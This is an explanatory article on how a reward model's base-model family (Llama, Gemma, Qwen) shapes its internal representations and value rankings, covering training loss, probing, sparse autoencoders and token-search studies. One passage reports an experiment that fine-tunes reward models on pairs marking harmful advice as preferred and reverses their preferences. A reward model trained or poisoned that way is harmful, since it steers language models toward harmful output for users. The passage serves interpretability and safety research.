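# How the base model family shapes the internal representations of reward models

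## How a reward model is built from a base model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response. Because human judgement is slow and expensive, developers of language models collect a limited set of comparisons from people, fit a reward model to them, and then use the model instead of asking people. They can use the score to train a language model to write high-scoring responses, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to pick the best of several finished responses.

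Developers rarely train a reward model from scratch. They start from an existing language model, called the base model, which usually belongs to a family of related models such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Nearly all of the reward model's weights come from the base model, which raises the question of how much of the reward model's behaviour was already determined before training on human preferences began.

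*Sailing by the Stars*, a survey by Wu (2025), distinguishes three kinds of reward model: scalar models, which output a number; generative models, which write a critique; and semi-scalar models, which do both. Some methods train the language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. Here, "reward model" means the scalar kind.

### Replacing the output layer

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The last layer leaves a final hidden state h at every position, a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of Llama 3.1 8B. To predict the next token, the model multiplies h by a large matrix, the unembedding, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, describe the conversion in one step: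 take that matrix out and put a single column in its place. The output is then one weighted sum,

r = w_r·h + b

where w_r is the reward direction, a vector as long as h, and b is a constant. The formula uses h at the last token only, because a model that reads left to right has the whole prompt and response behind it only there. The default code that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints for his readers picks the last token that is not padding, usually the marker that ends the sequence.

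A few well-known reward models depart from this design. ArmoRM, built on Llama 3 8B, has an output layer that scores 19 separate objectives, and it weights those scores differently depending on the prompt, so it has no single reward direction. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, uses the average of the 19 objectives' directions instead.

### What the training loss constrains

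The training data are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one of them marked as preferred. The standard way to learn from them goes back to Bradley and Terry, who in 1952 proposed a model of paired comparisons. Each item i has a positive strength p_i, and a judge picks i over j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as e raised to a score, divide top and bottom by the numerator, and the probability that people prefer response y⁺ to response y⁻ on prompt x becomes

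P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs:

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

The training loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding the same quantity C(x) to both leaves it unchanged, even if C(x) varies from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore call the model underdetermined in *Helping or Herding?*, and they add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores to pull them towards zero. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the manual for a widely used open-source trainer, offers the same penalty with a recommended strength of 0.01.

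The penalty sets the zero point of a reward model's scores but not their scale, so raw scores from different reward models are not comparable. On the same kind of helpfulness pairs, Nadaf measured an average score gap of 6.4 in one Skywork reward model and 0.08 in ArmoRM, even though both are built on a Llama 8B model. Studies that compare reward models therefore compare rankings. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, so little is lost by ignoring the raw scores.

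When the linear output layer is substituted into the loss, the constant b cancels along with C(x), and the gap becomes w_r·(h⁺ − h⁻). If the hidden states are held fixed, fitting w_r is logistic regression on their differences, which is how *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training. Responses with the same h therefore get the same score. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores can be meaningfully compared only between items, or features of items, that are connected by similar training comparisons. Far from those comparisons, the loss imposes very little, so whatever features the base model's representation has there can directly affect the score.

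### What a family hands down

Models in one family share, more or less, their pretraining text, an architecture (the design of the layers), a tokenizer (the rule for cutting text into tokens), a small range of widths and depths, and the developer's recipe for instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Two families can differ in all of these at once, so a disagreement between a Llama reward model and a Gemma reward model is not enough to show which difference caused it.

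In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 IT 2B, two instruction-tuned models that differ in every item on the list. Llama leaned towards words of freedom and achievement, and Gemma towards words of love and care. These differences also appeared in the pretrained versions of both models, so the researchers could rule out instruction tuning as the source. Because the models use different tokenizers, this check covered only the 82 nouns on the study's word list that both vocabularies contain.

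A reward model inherits everything from the base model except the unembedding. Hugging Face's trainer loads the base model's tokenizer by default and wraps conversations in a chat template, which marks where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. The same preference pair therefore becomes different token sequences for a Llama reward model and a Qwen reward model. The base model's width also fixes the length of w_r, the reward head's weight vector.

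Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the base model, but the tokenizer, the width and the number of layers ordinarily stay the same. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is more restrictive. It freezes each original matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is scaled and added to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-32 correction has 262,144 adjustable numbers, or 1.6 percent as many. Christian and colleagues used rank 32 in their own training runs. The new output layer has no trained weights to inherit, and Hugging Face advises LoRA users in its manual to list this layer explicitly for full training, because it may not learn properly otherwise.

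In one particular setting, Puri and Prakash found that training changed a reward model's representations much more than its output layer. They further trained two finished reward models, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and one on Qwen3 8B, on 1,000 pairs that marked harmful advice as preferred. The angle between the hidden states of sound and harmful answers at the last token shrank from 27.6 degrees to about 4 in the Llama model and from 31.3 to about 12 in the Qwen model. The reward direction, w_r, was also trainable but turned by less than half a degree. Full fine-tuning of the Llama model gave similar results. A reward model can therefore reverse its preferences through changes in its representations while w_r barely moves. The experiment doesn't show how far a new w_r moves at the start of training, because the learning rate was low, the run lasted one epoch, and the output layer had already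 been through its main training.

Researchers can estimate how much a model represents about the quality of a response before reward training by using a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen model's activations. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) probed for six qualities, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. On the easier version of their test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 75.2 percent without any reward training, while the best reward model they tested at that size, also built on Llama 3.1, averaged 79.6. Reward training can evidently also make a property harder to read from the final hidden state. On harmlessness, probes of Llama 2 13B Chat reached 78.1 percent, but probes of UltraRM-13B, a reward model from the same family, reached 54.5, not far above chance.

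### Features, and what each one adds to a score

To say which properties a reward model uses, one has to take h apart. The architecture gives a first way of doing so. A transformer carries one vector per token through all its layers, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. A layer has two parts that do the adding: an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP part, which works on each token separately. The stream at the end is therefore the starting vector plus a sum of outputs, and because the reward formula is linear, the score splits the same way:

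r = w_r·(starting vector) + Σ over layers of [ w_r·(attention output) + w_r·(MLP output) ] + b.

A 32-layer model has 65 such terms, plus the constant. Nadaf's library is built on this equation, which can also be used to read the stream after each layer. Just before the output layer, however, a transformer rescales the stream by a factor that depends on the entire vector. Nadaf folds this rescaling into w_r, so the split is exact only when the factor is fixed at its value for the given text.

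Splitting by layer shows where a contribution enters, but not what it is about. To find that out, researchers look for features, which are directions in activation space that respond to a recognisable property of the text. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a small reward model from features of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. The ten features most useful for telling true answers from false include ones automatically labelled "Negation or disagreement", "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling".

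Features like these come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the standard form, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out, an encoder turns the activation x into a list of strengths f, and a decoder builds an approximation x̂ from them:

f = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), x̂ = W_D f + b_D

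loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of W_D are the feature directions d₁, d₂, …, and there are many more of them than x has dimensions. The first term of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, so the network learns to reconstruct each activation from few features, and λ controls the size of this penalty. A common variant drops the second term and keeps only the k strongest features.

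Since the output layer is linear, any way of writing h as a sum is also a way of writing the score as a sum, an observation on which *IR³* (2026) bases what it calls a reward scorecard. Take a response whose final state is

h = 2·d₁ + 1·d₂

and suppose that d₁ responds to reasons given for a claim and d₂ to flattery. Let w_r·d₁ = 0.5 and w_r·d₂ = −0.3, and leave the constants at zero. The first feature contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, the second contributes 1 × (−0.3) = −0.3, and the score is 0.7. A rival response with h = 1·d₁ + 3·d₂ gets 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. The gap is 1.1, so the reward model gives the first response a 75 percent chance of being the preferred one. Two separate things go into each contribution: how strongly the feature is present, which depends on the text, and the number w_r·d, which is a fixed property of the model.

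Real decompositions are less tidy. The dictionary never rebuilds h perfectly, and the part it misses also has a score. A contribution is also not always a cause. If the SAE works on h itself, then removing a feature changes the score by exactly its contribution, because nothing but the linear layer comes afterwards. Earlier in the network, later layers respond to the same signal, and the arithmetic can mislead badly. Nadaf compared the contributions of attention and MLP parts with the results of activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another input and measures how the output changes. The two rankings did not agree in either of the reward models tested: the average rank correlation was −0.26 in one and −0.03 in the other. (Each figure rests on three preference pairs, so the size of the disagreement is uncertain.)

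### Equal accuracy from different features

A second reward model could have the same two features but with w_r·d₁ = 1.1 and w_r·d₂ = 0. It would score the two responses above at 2.2 and 1.1. The gap is again 1.1, so the loss on that pair is the same, even though flattery has no effect on this model's scores. More pairs like that one would not distinguish the two models, but a single pair that differed only in flattery would.

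Statisticians call the general situation model multiplicity. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), following Black, Raghavan and Barocas, defines it as the existence of models that are equally accurate on a task but differ internally. When the models differ in their individual predictions, this is called predictive multiplicity. *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning* (2022) adds the term representational multiplicity for internal differences, which may or may not affect the output.

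Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. From each copy they trained five reward models per task, which gave 25 per task at each size. At the middle size, accuracy on held-out pairs was 69.3 percent for summaries and 68.5 percent for dialogue, with standard deviations below one point. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs had to choose the best of 16 candidate responses, they chose differently more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports substantial variation even among reward models trained from one Gemma 2B model on the same data. The gaps between responses' scores varied, which adding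 a constant to the scores cannot explain.

The five T5 models had the same architecture, tokenizer and corpus, yet their reward models still diverged. A Llama reward model and a Gemma reward model would therefore disagree about something even if family had no effect. To count as a family effect, a difference has to be larger or more consistent than the differences among the T5 reward models. Christian and colleagues argue that the differences they found are consistent, since the same tendency recurs across versions and sizes within each family.

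### Three claims about families

The claim that the base model family shapes the reward model can mean at least three things. Suppose two reward models are trained on identical preference data but built from base models of different families.

1. Their scores differ: they rank the same responses differently, by more than reward models within one family do.
2. The features available to them differ: the hidden state of one carries some property as a usable direction, and the hidden state of the other lacks it or carries it only faintly.
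3. The weighting differs: both have the feature, but w_r·d has another sign, or another size relative to the rest.

The first claim can be true because of the second, the third, or both. The second and third can also be true when benchmark scores agree, as in the example of the two models and flattery. Puri and Prakash's results give reason for caution about the third, since w_r·d also changes when d changes and w_r stays fixed.

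The claims need different evidence. Anyone who can run two reward models can test the first. The second requires probes or feature dictionaries for both models. The third also requires a way to establish that a direction in one model and a direction in the other are the same feature, even though their hidden states may differ in width and so have different numbers of coordinates. Unsurprisingly, most direct comparisons between families concern scores, while most work on the internals of reward models stays within one family. For example, both models that Nadaf examined internally are Llamas. Christian and colleagues, whose evidence is of the first kind, say that showing how values pass from pretraining into a reward model will require mechanistic tools.

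## Released reward models: what they value and which family they come from

Many reward models are free to download, so the simplest way to look for a family effect is to give several of them the same question and compare their scores. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compares ten models this way, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. Nine were in the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard that ranks reward models by how often they give the better of two responses the higher score. The tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters.

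### Scoring every one-token answer

Researchers can test every short answer on a reward model because it scores any answer they give it, whereas they have to sample a language model many times to learn what it tends to answer. In exhaustive token search, the researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the model score every token in its vocabulary as the response, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. Sorting the scores gives the best and worst one-token answers with certainty. The vocabularies include word fragments, pieces of code, emoji and several versions of common words, so "love", "Love" and "LOVE" each get a score.

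The best-known result compares two models from one developer's GRM series. The model built on Gemma 2 2B scored "LOVE" highest, followed closely by "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The model built on Llama 3.2 3B ranked "freedom" first at 3.36, narrowly ahead of "LOVE" at 3.25, on a list that runs down to −11.4. The two lists differed more at the bottom, where the Gemma model placed slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model placed mostly fragments of code.

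An appendix with the top twenty tokens of all ten models shows how typical this pair is.

| Reward model | Base model | Size | RewardBench rank, January 2025 | Top token | "Freedom" in top twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 | 27B | 2 | LOVE | no |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Gemma 2 | 27B | 3 | LOVE | no |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 | 27B | 5 | LOVE | no |
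| GRM-Gemma2-2B | Gemma 2 | 2B | 31 | LOVE | no |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Llama 3.1 | 8B | 10 | LIFE | no |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 | 8B | 11 | LOVE | yes |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 | 8B | 12 | Love | yes |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Llama 3 | 8B | 17 | LOVE | no |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | Llama 3.2 | 3B | 19 | freedom | yes |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Llama 3 | 8B | 20 | LOVE | no |

Some spelling of "love" ranks first in eight of the ten models, including four of the six Llama models. "Freedom" ranks first in only one, but it reaches the top twenty in three Llama models and in no Gemma model. The lists therefore differ by family in the direction the example suggests, but much less sharply.

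To compare whole rankings, the researchers computed Kendall's τ for each pair of models, which is the share of token pairs that both models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. All the correlations were positive. The researchers then used representational similarity analysis, a technique from neuroscience, to measure how well a shared base model predicts a high correlation. In their 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues report an R² of 0.27, which means that the base model accounts for about 27 percent of the variance in how similar the rankings are.

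That figure also includes the effects of other factors that vary with the base model. In 2025, Christian and colleagues found that developer, model size and RewardBench rank each predicted similarity too when tested alone. When they put all four in one regression, RewardBench rank accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the base model's effect fell short of the usual significance threshold (p < .10). A stepwise procedure kept both, with a coefficient of 0.69 for rank and 0.05 for base model. These results may understate the base model's influence. A better base model can raise a reward model's rank, so holding rank constant would remove part of that influence. Ten models are too few for a regression to settle which interpretation is right.

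### Agency and communion

Top tokens are good illustrations but hard to test, so Christian and colleagues (2026) scored the same ten models on word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated for other purposes. One list covers the "Big Two" dimensions of social psychology: agency, or the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills", "capability"), and communion, or relationships with others ("love", "friends", "relationships"). Many of its entries are stems such as "achiev*", which the researchers completed by hand because automatic completion turned "win*" into "winter" and "wing". The second list, the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2, covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

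They also replaced the single question with 54. Combining three adjectives, three scopes ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of requesting a single word gives 27 questions about the best thing, and the same scheme gives 27 about the worst. For each reward model and question, they ranked 263 Big Two entries and 2,040 from the moral dictionary, and took the median rank of each category. They analysed these medians with a mixed-effects linear model, which estimates the effects of the base model, the wording and the word category. It treats all the results from one reward model as a group, so that 54 similar questions to that model don't count as 54 independent pieces of evidence.

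On questions about the best thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group means divided by their typical spread. The researchers call this a medium effect. If the ranks in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a rank drawn at random from the higher-ranking group would be higher than one drawn from the other group about 61 times in 100, so the groups overlap a great deal.

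On questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed, and the interaction between word category, base model and type of question was significant at p < .001. The reversal matters because a reward model might give some words high scores whatever the question. In 2025, Christian and colleagues found a bias of this kind. More common English words scored higher in eight of the ten models on the "greatest thing" question, and in five after they controlled for how positive the words were. They suspected that this bias came from the base model. But a bias toward common words would raise a word's score on both kinds of question, and agency and communion words moved in opposite directions.

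The difference between the families is also relative, since even the Llama reward models put more communion words than agency words in their top ten. Among tokens that both vocabularies contain, a Gemma reward model's top ten included on average 5 communion words and no agency words. For a Llama reward model, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33, and the agency words had an average rank of 6.67, against 3.75 for communion words.

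The moral dictionary gave a more mixed picture. The table shows which family ranked each kind of word higher.

| Words for | Best thing | Worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | no significant difference |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

Care is the only moral foundation that shows the same pattern as agency and communion. Llama reward models rank authority words higher than Gemma reward models do, both as the best thing and as the worst thing. This looks more like a general tendency to score those words highly as answers than like valuing authority. Gemma reward models show the same pattern for loyalty and sanctity. The researchers chose agency and communion for closer study because that finding was the clearest, so selection probably inflated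 the effect a little, and the finding needed to be checked on other data.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

If reward models inherit the difference, the base models should show it before any reward training. Christian and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B the 54 questions and ranked nouns by the probability each model gave them as the next token. The same split appeared, including the reversal, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

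The three-way interaction has an F value of 58.3 for the instruction-tuned models and 43.2 for the pretrained ones, each on 1 and 208 degrees of freedom. The 208 is the 216 medians (54 questions × two models × two word categories) minus the eight averages that the analysis estimates. Because the sample is made up of questions, not models, these results are strong evidence only that two particular models differ reliably across rewordings. A sceptic could still say that any two language models would differ somehow.

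It is also somewhat unclear what the pretrained ranking measures. An appendix to the 2025 study lists the twenty most likely first tokens from pretrained Gemma 2 2B on the "greatest thing" question. Most are openers such as "The", "Well" and "Uh", and "love" is not among them, though the instruction-tuned version does put "Love" near the top. The pretrained comparison therefore covers how the model ranks words it was unlikely to start its answer with. That ranking may still matter a good deal for a reward model, which has to score unlikely answers too.

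### The reward that separates two language models

To compare base models over the whole shared vocabulary, the researchers borrowed a result from the theory of RLHF. In RLHF a developer adjusts a language model π to earn a high reward r without straying far from the starting model π_base. For a given prompt x, the aim is to maximise

Σ_y π(y|x)·r(x, y) − β·KL(π ‖ π_base)

where KL(π ‖ π_base) = Σ_y π(y|x)·log[ π(y|x) / π_base(y|x) ] measures how far π has moved, and β sets the price of moving. To find the best π, define a candidate

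π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x)·e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

in which Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log[ π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x) ] + β·log Z(x).

Substituting this expression for r into the objective cancels the π_base terms and leaves β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

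The formula for r can be used in the other direction. Take any two language models π₁ and π₂ with the same tokens, and imagine that π₂ is what came out when someone fine-tuned π₁ on a reward. That reward must have been

r(x, y) = β·log[ π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x) ] + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cannot affect the ranking. (Christian and colleagues write the price of moving as 1/β, in which case the factor before the logarithm should be 1/β as well.) Nobody made Llama by fine-tuning Gemma, of course. The implicit reward describes what it would have taken, and one can sort the vocabulary by it exactly as in exhaustive token search.

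In practice the raw log ratio gives a useless list. A language model assigns some tiny probability to every token, including the tens of thousands that it would never produce as an answer, and the ratio between two tiny numbers can be enormous. The researchers therefore weight the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. With p for the first model's probability and q for the second's, the mixture-weighted log ratio is

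MWLR = ½(p + q)·(log q − log p).

If the first model gives a word probability 0.1 and the second gives it 0.6, the log ratio is log 6, or 1.79, the weight is 0.35, and the score is about 0.63. A junk token with probabilities 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶ has a log ratio of 13.8, nearly eight times as large, but its weight is about 0.0000005, so its score is only about 0.000007. Swapping the two models changes only the sign of each score, which is useful when neither model came first.

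The weighted score is better understood as a measure of where the two models' likely answers differ. It is no longer the reward in the derivation, and fine-tuning Gemma on it would not produce Llama.

To check that the measure finds a real change in values, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to favor ten words from the authority list, such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". They paired each word with 36 questions and trained on the resulting 360 examples for 50 epochs. The fine-tuned model answered all nine held-out questions with one of the ten words. Of eight candidate measures, four ranked all ten words in their top ten when the test used the same chat template as the training. Without that template, the mixture-weighted log ratio tied for best with a version that weights by q alone, and the researchers chose the mixture-weighted version because it is symmetric. The test was fairly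 easy, though, because the ten words had become the model's most likely answers. It therefore provides little evidence of how well the measure would detect a slight shift across many improbable words.

The measure compared the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing" question, ranking 85,517 shared tokens. "Freedom" came first on the Llama side, with a score of 0.50. "Love" came second to last, at −0.39. The pair of asterisks that opens bold text came last, at −0.51, so one of the largest differences between these models is in formatting. "Friend", possibly the start of "Friendship", was sixth on the Llama side, although communion words would be expected on the Gemma side.

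The researchers then compared every instruction-tuned Llama 3 model from 1B to 70B parameters with every Gemma 2 model from 2B to 27B, making 21 pairs. In every pair, "Freedom" scored above "Love" and "Love" was in the bottom two. "Freedom" ranked among the highest in 17 pairs. The difference keeps the same direction across sizes and minor versions, which is the best evidence that it is more than the variation expected between any two models. However, the pairs reuse about ten models and all concern one question and two words.

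Christian and colleagues also report that the gap almost always grows with model size, but this trend is harder to interpret. When they compared Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma models of 2B, 9B and 27B, the score for "Freedom" rose from 0.50 to 0.83 to 1.29. The Llama model was the same each time, so the increase must come from Gemma giving the word less probability. If Llama's probability is 0.3 and Gemma's falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the score rises from 0.86 to 1.89, though a user would be unlikely to see Gemma give that answer in either case. The gap may grow only because larger models put more of their probability on their most likely word.

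### How much ten reward models can support

Several of the ten reward models share ancestors or training data. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka started from Skywork's second Gemma reward model rather than Gemma itself, so the three 27B Gemma models in the sample are two Skywork models and a descendant of one of them. The sample's four Gemma reward models come from only two separate lineages. URM started from Skywork's first Llama reward model, and *GRM Llama3 8B rewardmodel ft* finished its training on Skywork's preference data. At least eight of the ten models learned from some version of that data. This overlap makes it less likely that different training data explain the family split, but the sample provides little evidence about reward models trained on other data.

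The Gemma models also tend to be larger. Three of the four have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama model has more than 8 billion, so an effect of size could look like an effect of family. But the small GRM models, a 2B Gemma and a 3B Llama, also differ in the expected direction, as do the token probabilities of base models at those sizes. In the 21 comparisons, the direction held even where the Llama model was far larger than the Gemma one. Size alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the result, though it may well have affected the figure of 0.40 to 0.43.

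A more basic worry is that nobody uses reward models to grade single words. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that responses in Skywork's training data average 527 tokens, and that half of the pairs in the largest part of the collection are about mathematics. A one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing in the world is very different from anything in such data, which gives the base model's own features the most room to affect the score. Exhaustive token search may therefore be unusually sensitive to inheritance but a poor guide to how much inheritance matters in ordinary use. A family difference that moves "freedom" by several places might have no noticeable effect on the score of a 500-word reply, which has many other properties.

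Christian and colleagues answer that longer responses show the same patterns, citing the 2025 study's search for longer high-scoring answers. That search repeatedly swaps tokens in a draft to raise its score, and the best two- and three-token answers it found were built around "LOVE" and "LIFE". But the researchers ran the search at those lengths only on the 2B Gemma reward model. The result supports the idea that, within one model, the scores of single tokens predict the scores of short phrases. Testing whether the difference between families persists in longer text would require running the same search on a Llama model.

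The 2025 study includes one comparison of all ten models that goes beyond single tokens, a ranking of some 7,500 people, things and concepts from a website where visitors vote on which of two items is better. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first. One 27B Gemma model ranked "Compassion" first and another "Imagination", while the top choices of two 8B Llama models were "Sports bra" and "Gödel, Escher, Bach". The average τ between models was 0.55. Disagreement within families was clearly large here, and the top choices do not divide neatly into love and freedom.

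Another limitation is that the top-ten counts, token probabilities and mixture-weighted scores cover only tokens that are in both families' vocabularies. The main word-list analysis doesn't seem to have this limitation, because a reward model can score multi-token words as easily as single-token ones.

### Skywork's models as near-controls

The cleanest comparison among released models would be a pair that shares a developer, a recipe and a dataset, and differs only in the base model. The two small GRM models, with their "love" and "freedom", come close, but their training data may have differed. Christian and colleagues describe them as trained on the same preference data, but each was trained in two rounds, and the developer names different data for the first. According to *GRM Gemma2 2B sftreg*, the developer's description of the Gemma model after that round, its data were a mixture with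 a safety dataset added. The Llama model's were a different collection of about 700,000 pairs. The two collections may overlap heavily, but extra safety data on the Gemma side would fit the bottoms of the two lists, where the Gemma model has violence and slurs and the Llama model has program code. The first round also included a term meant to preserve the model's ability to generate text, which might keep more of the base model's character than ordinary reward training does.

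Skywork's pair is a better control. Skywork states on its model card that it trained both v0.2 models, a 27B Gemma and an 8B Llama, from instruction-tuned models on the same set of about 80,000 preference pairs. An earlier pair of models shared a version of that dataset that still included 4,957 preference pairs overlapping with RewardBench's prompts, but the earlier Llama model is not among the ten. The v0.2 models still differ in size, and Liu and colleagues used different learning rates for the 8B and 27B models.

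The two models are almost equally accurate. In October 2024 the Gemma model scored 94.3 on RewardBench and the Llama model 93.1, and their scores were within two points of each other in every category. But their highest-scoring tokens are quite different. The Gemma model's top twenty are all spellings of "love", "joy", "happiness", "life", "bliss" and "peace". The Llama model's list starts with "LIFE" and "LOVE", then includes "disputed", "opinion" and "imagination", with "debated", "Depends" and "Unsure" further down. It does not include "Freedom". For comparison within the Gemma family, Skywork's earlier Gemma model has a top twenty very similar to its successor's, with "Connection" as the main addition.

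The most visible difference between the best-controlled pair of released models is in how they score answers that decline to take a position, rather than in agency versus communion. Words such as "opinion", "disputed" or "subjective" appear in the top twenty of four of the six Llama models and none of the Gemma models, so they separate the families slightly better than "freedom" does. The 2026 analysis could not have detected this because neither of its word lists has a category for hedging. The families also differ in agency and communion, but there is no particular reason to think that this is the main difference.

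The shared dataset also relies heavily on Llama models. According to Liu and colleagues, Llama 3 and 3.1 models wrote both responses in about 73 percent of the pairs, and ArmoRM, a Llama-based reward model that is also one of the ten, was used to determine which response was better. Both Skywork models were therefore trained largely on a Llama-based model's ratings of Llama text. This would likely pull the Gemma model towards Llama's preferences, in which case the remaining difference between the two models understates the original one. The data could also affect the two base models differently, since the Llama text comes from the same family as only one of them.

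*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a later series, allows a comparison at equal size. It includes reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, apparently trained on the same 26 million curated pairs. The Llama model averaged 80.0 on one four-part benchmark and the Qwen model 73.3. On another benchmark, the averages were 82.5 and 76.2. These accuracy figures don't measure values, and the two studies of token scores did not include this series, which would be an obvious place to repeat them.

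### What a score leaves open about features

All of this evidence concerns outputs, and even the agreement between token probabilities and rewards tells us less about the models' internals than it might seem to. A base model computes its probability for "freedom" from the hidden state before the word, using the unembedding, while a reward model computes its score from a hidden state after the word, using w_r. Something in the layers the two models share must therefore carry the preference from one to the other, but we can't identify it from the scores.

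Scores also cannot show whether the Gemma reward models lack a feature for personal liberty or have one and give it little weight. Each score is a total in which every feature's strength has already been multiplied by its weight, so scoring every token in both vocabularies, on any number of questions, would not distinguish the two cases. The word "freedom" may even score higher because of a property unrelated to liberty, such as how common it is or how much it resembles an assistant's usual answers.

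## Training reward models on different bases with the same data

Released reward models usually differ in training data, size and recipe as well as in base model. To isolate the effect of the base model, researchers have to train their own reward models and vary only the base. Christian and colleagues did this with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They wanted to know whether the difference over agency and communion words they had found in released models would reappear, and whether enough training would remove it.

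### The training runs

The researchers trained both models on the same preference pairs, with the same Bradley-Terry loss and settings: LoRA updates of rank 32, a learning rate of 0.00001, 16 pairs per step and two passes through the data. The pairs came from two datasets that do not overlap, Skywork's collection of about 77,000 pairs and Unified Feedback, which has about 850,000. The researchers drew sets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

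The researchers saved a copy of each reward model every 1,000 steps and ran exhaustive token search on it. They compared how the two models ranked the agency and communion words in both vocabularies as answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The first copy had trained on 16,000 pairs. An earlier copy would have been hard to interpret because the new output layer starts with random weights.

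Trained on the Skywork data, the Llama reward model ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma model did. The gap was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the first four, and then hardly changed until the run ended at step 9,578. The rankings of the whole vocabulary settled at about the same time. By step 4,000, Kendall's τ with the final ranking was about 0.75 for Llama and 0.85 for Gemma, so roughly 88 and 93 percent of token pairs were already in their final order.

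As the gap closed, each model's word rankings moved towards the other's. Among the words whose ranks changed most, "choice" rose in the Gemma model, while "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers" fell. In the Llama model, "marriages" and "families" rose, while "accuracy" and "decision" fell.

The highest-ranked words differ from what the released models would suggest. After training, the Gemma model had spellings of "Wonder" and "sonder" and the word "Possibility" in its top five. The Llama model's top five were "groot", "LOVE", ".SUCCESS", "LIFE" and "imagination", so "LOVE" ranked near the top for Llama but not for Gemma. In these runs, the families differ in how they typically rank many words, which a reader who saw only the top answers would probably miss.

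The flat stretch is also weaker evidence that the gap is permanent than it first appears. The models had seen every Skywork pair once by about step 4,790, so the second half of the run repeated them. Repeating the 77,000 pairs evidently does not close the gap, but training on new pairs might.

In the Unified Feedback runs, the gap between Llama and Gemma at the end of training was smaller with more data, and the choice of dataset made little difference. Christian and colleagues conclude that mitigating the gap takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Runs with more pairs also trained for longer, since two passes through 13,000 pairs take about 1,600 steps and two passes through 106,000 take about 13,000. The plateau in the Skywork run makes it less likely that the extra steps alone narrowed the gap.

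### Qwen and the GRM models

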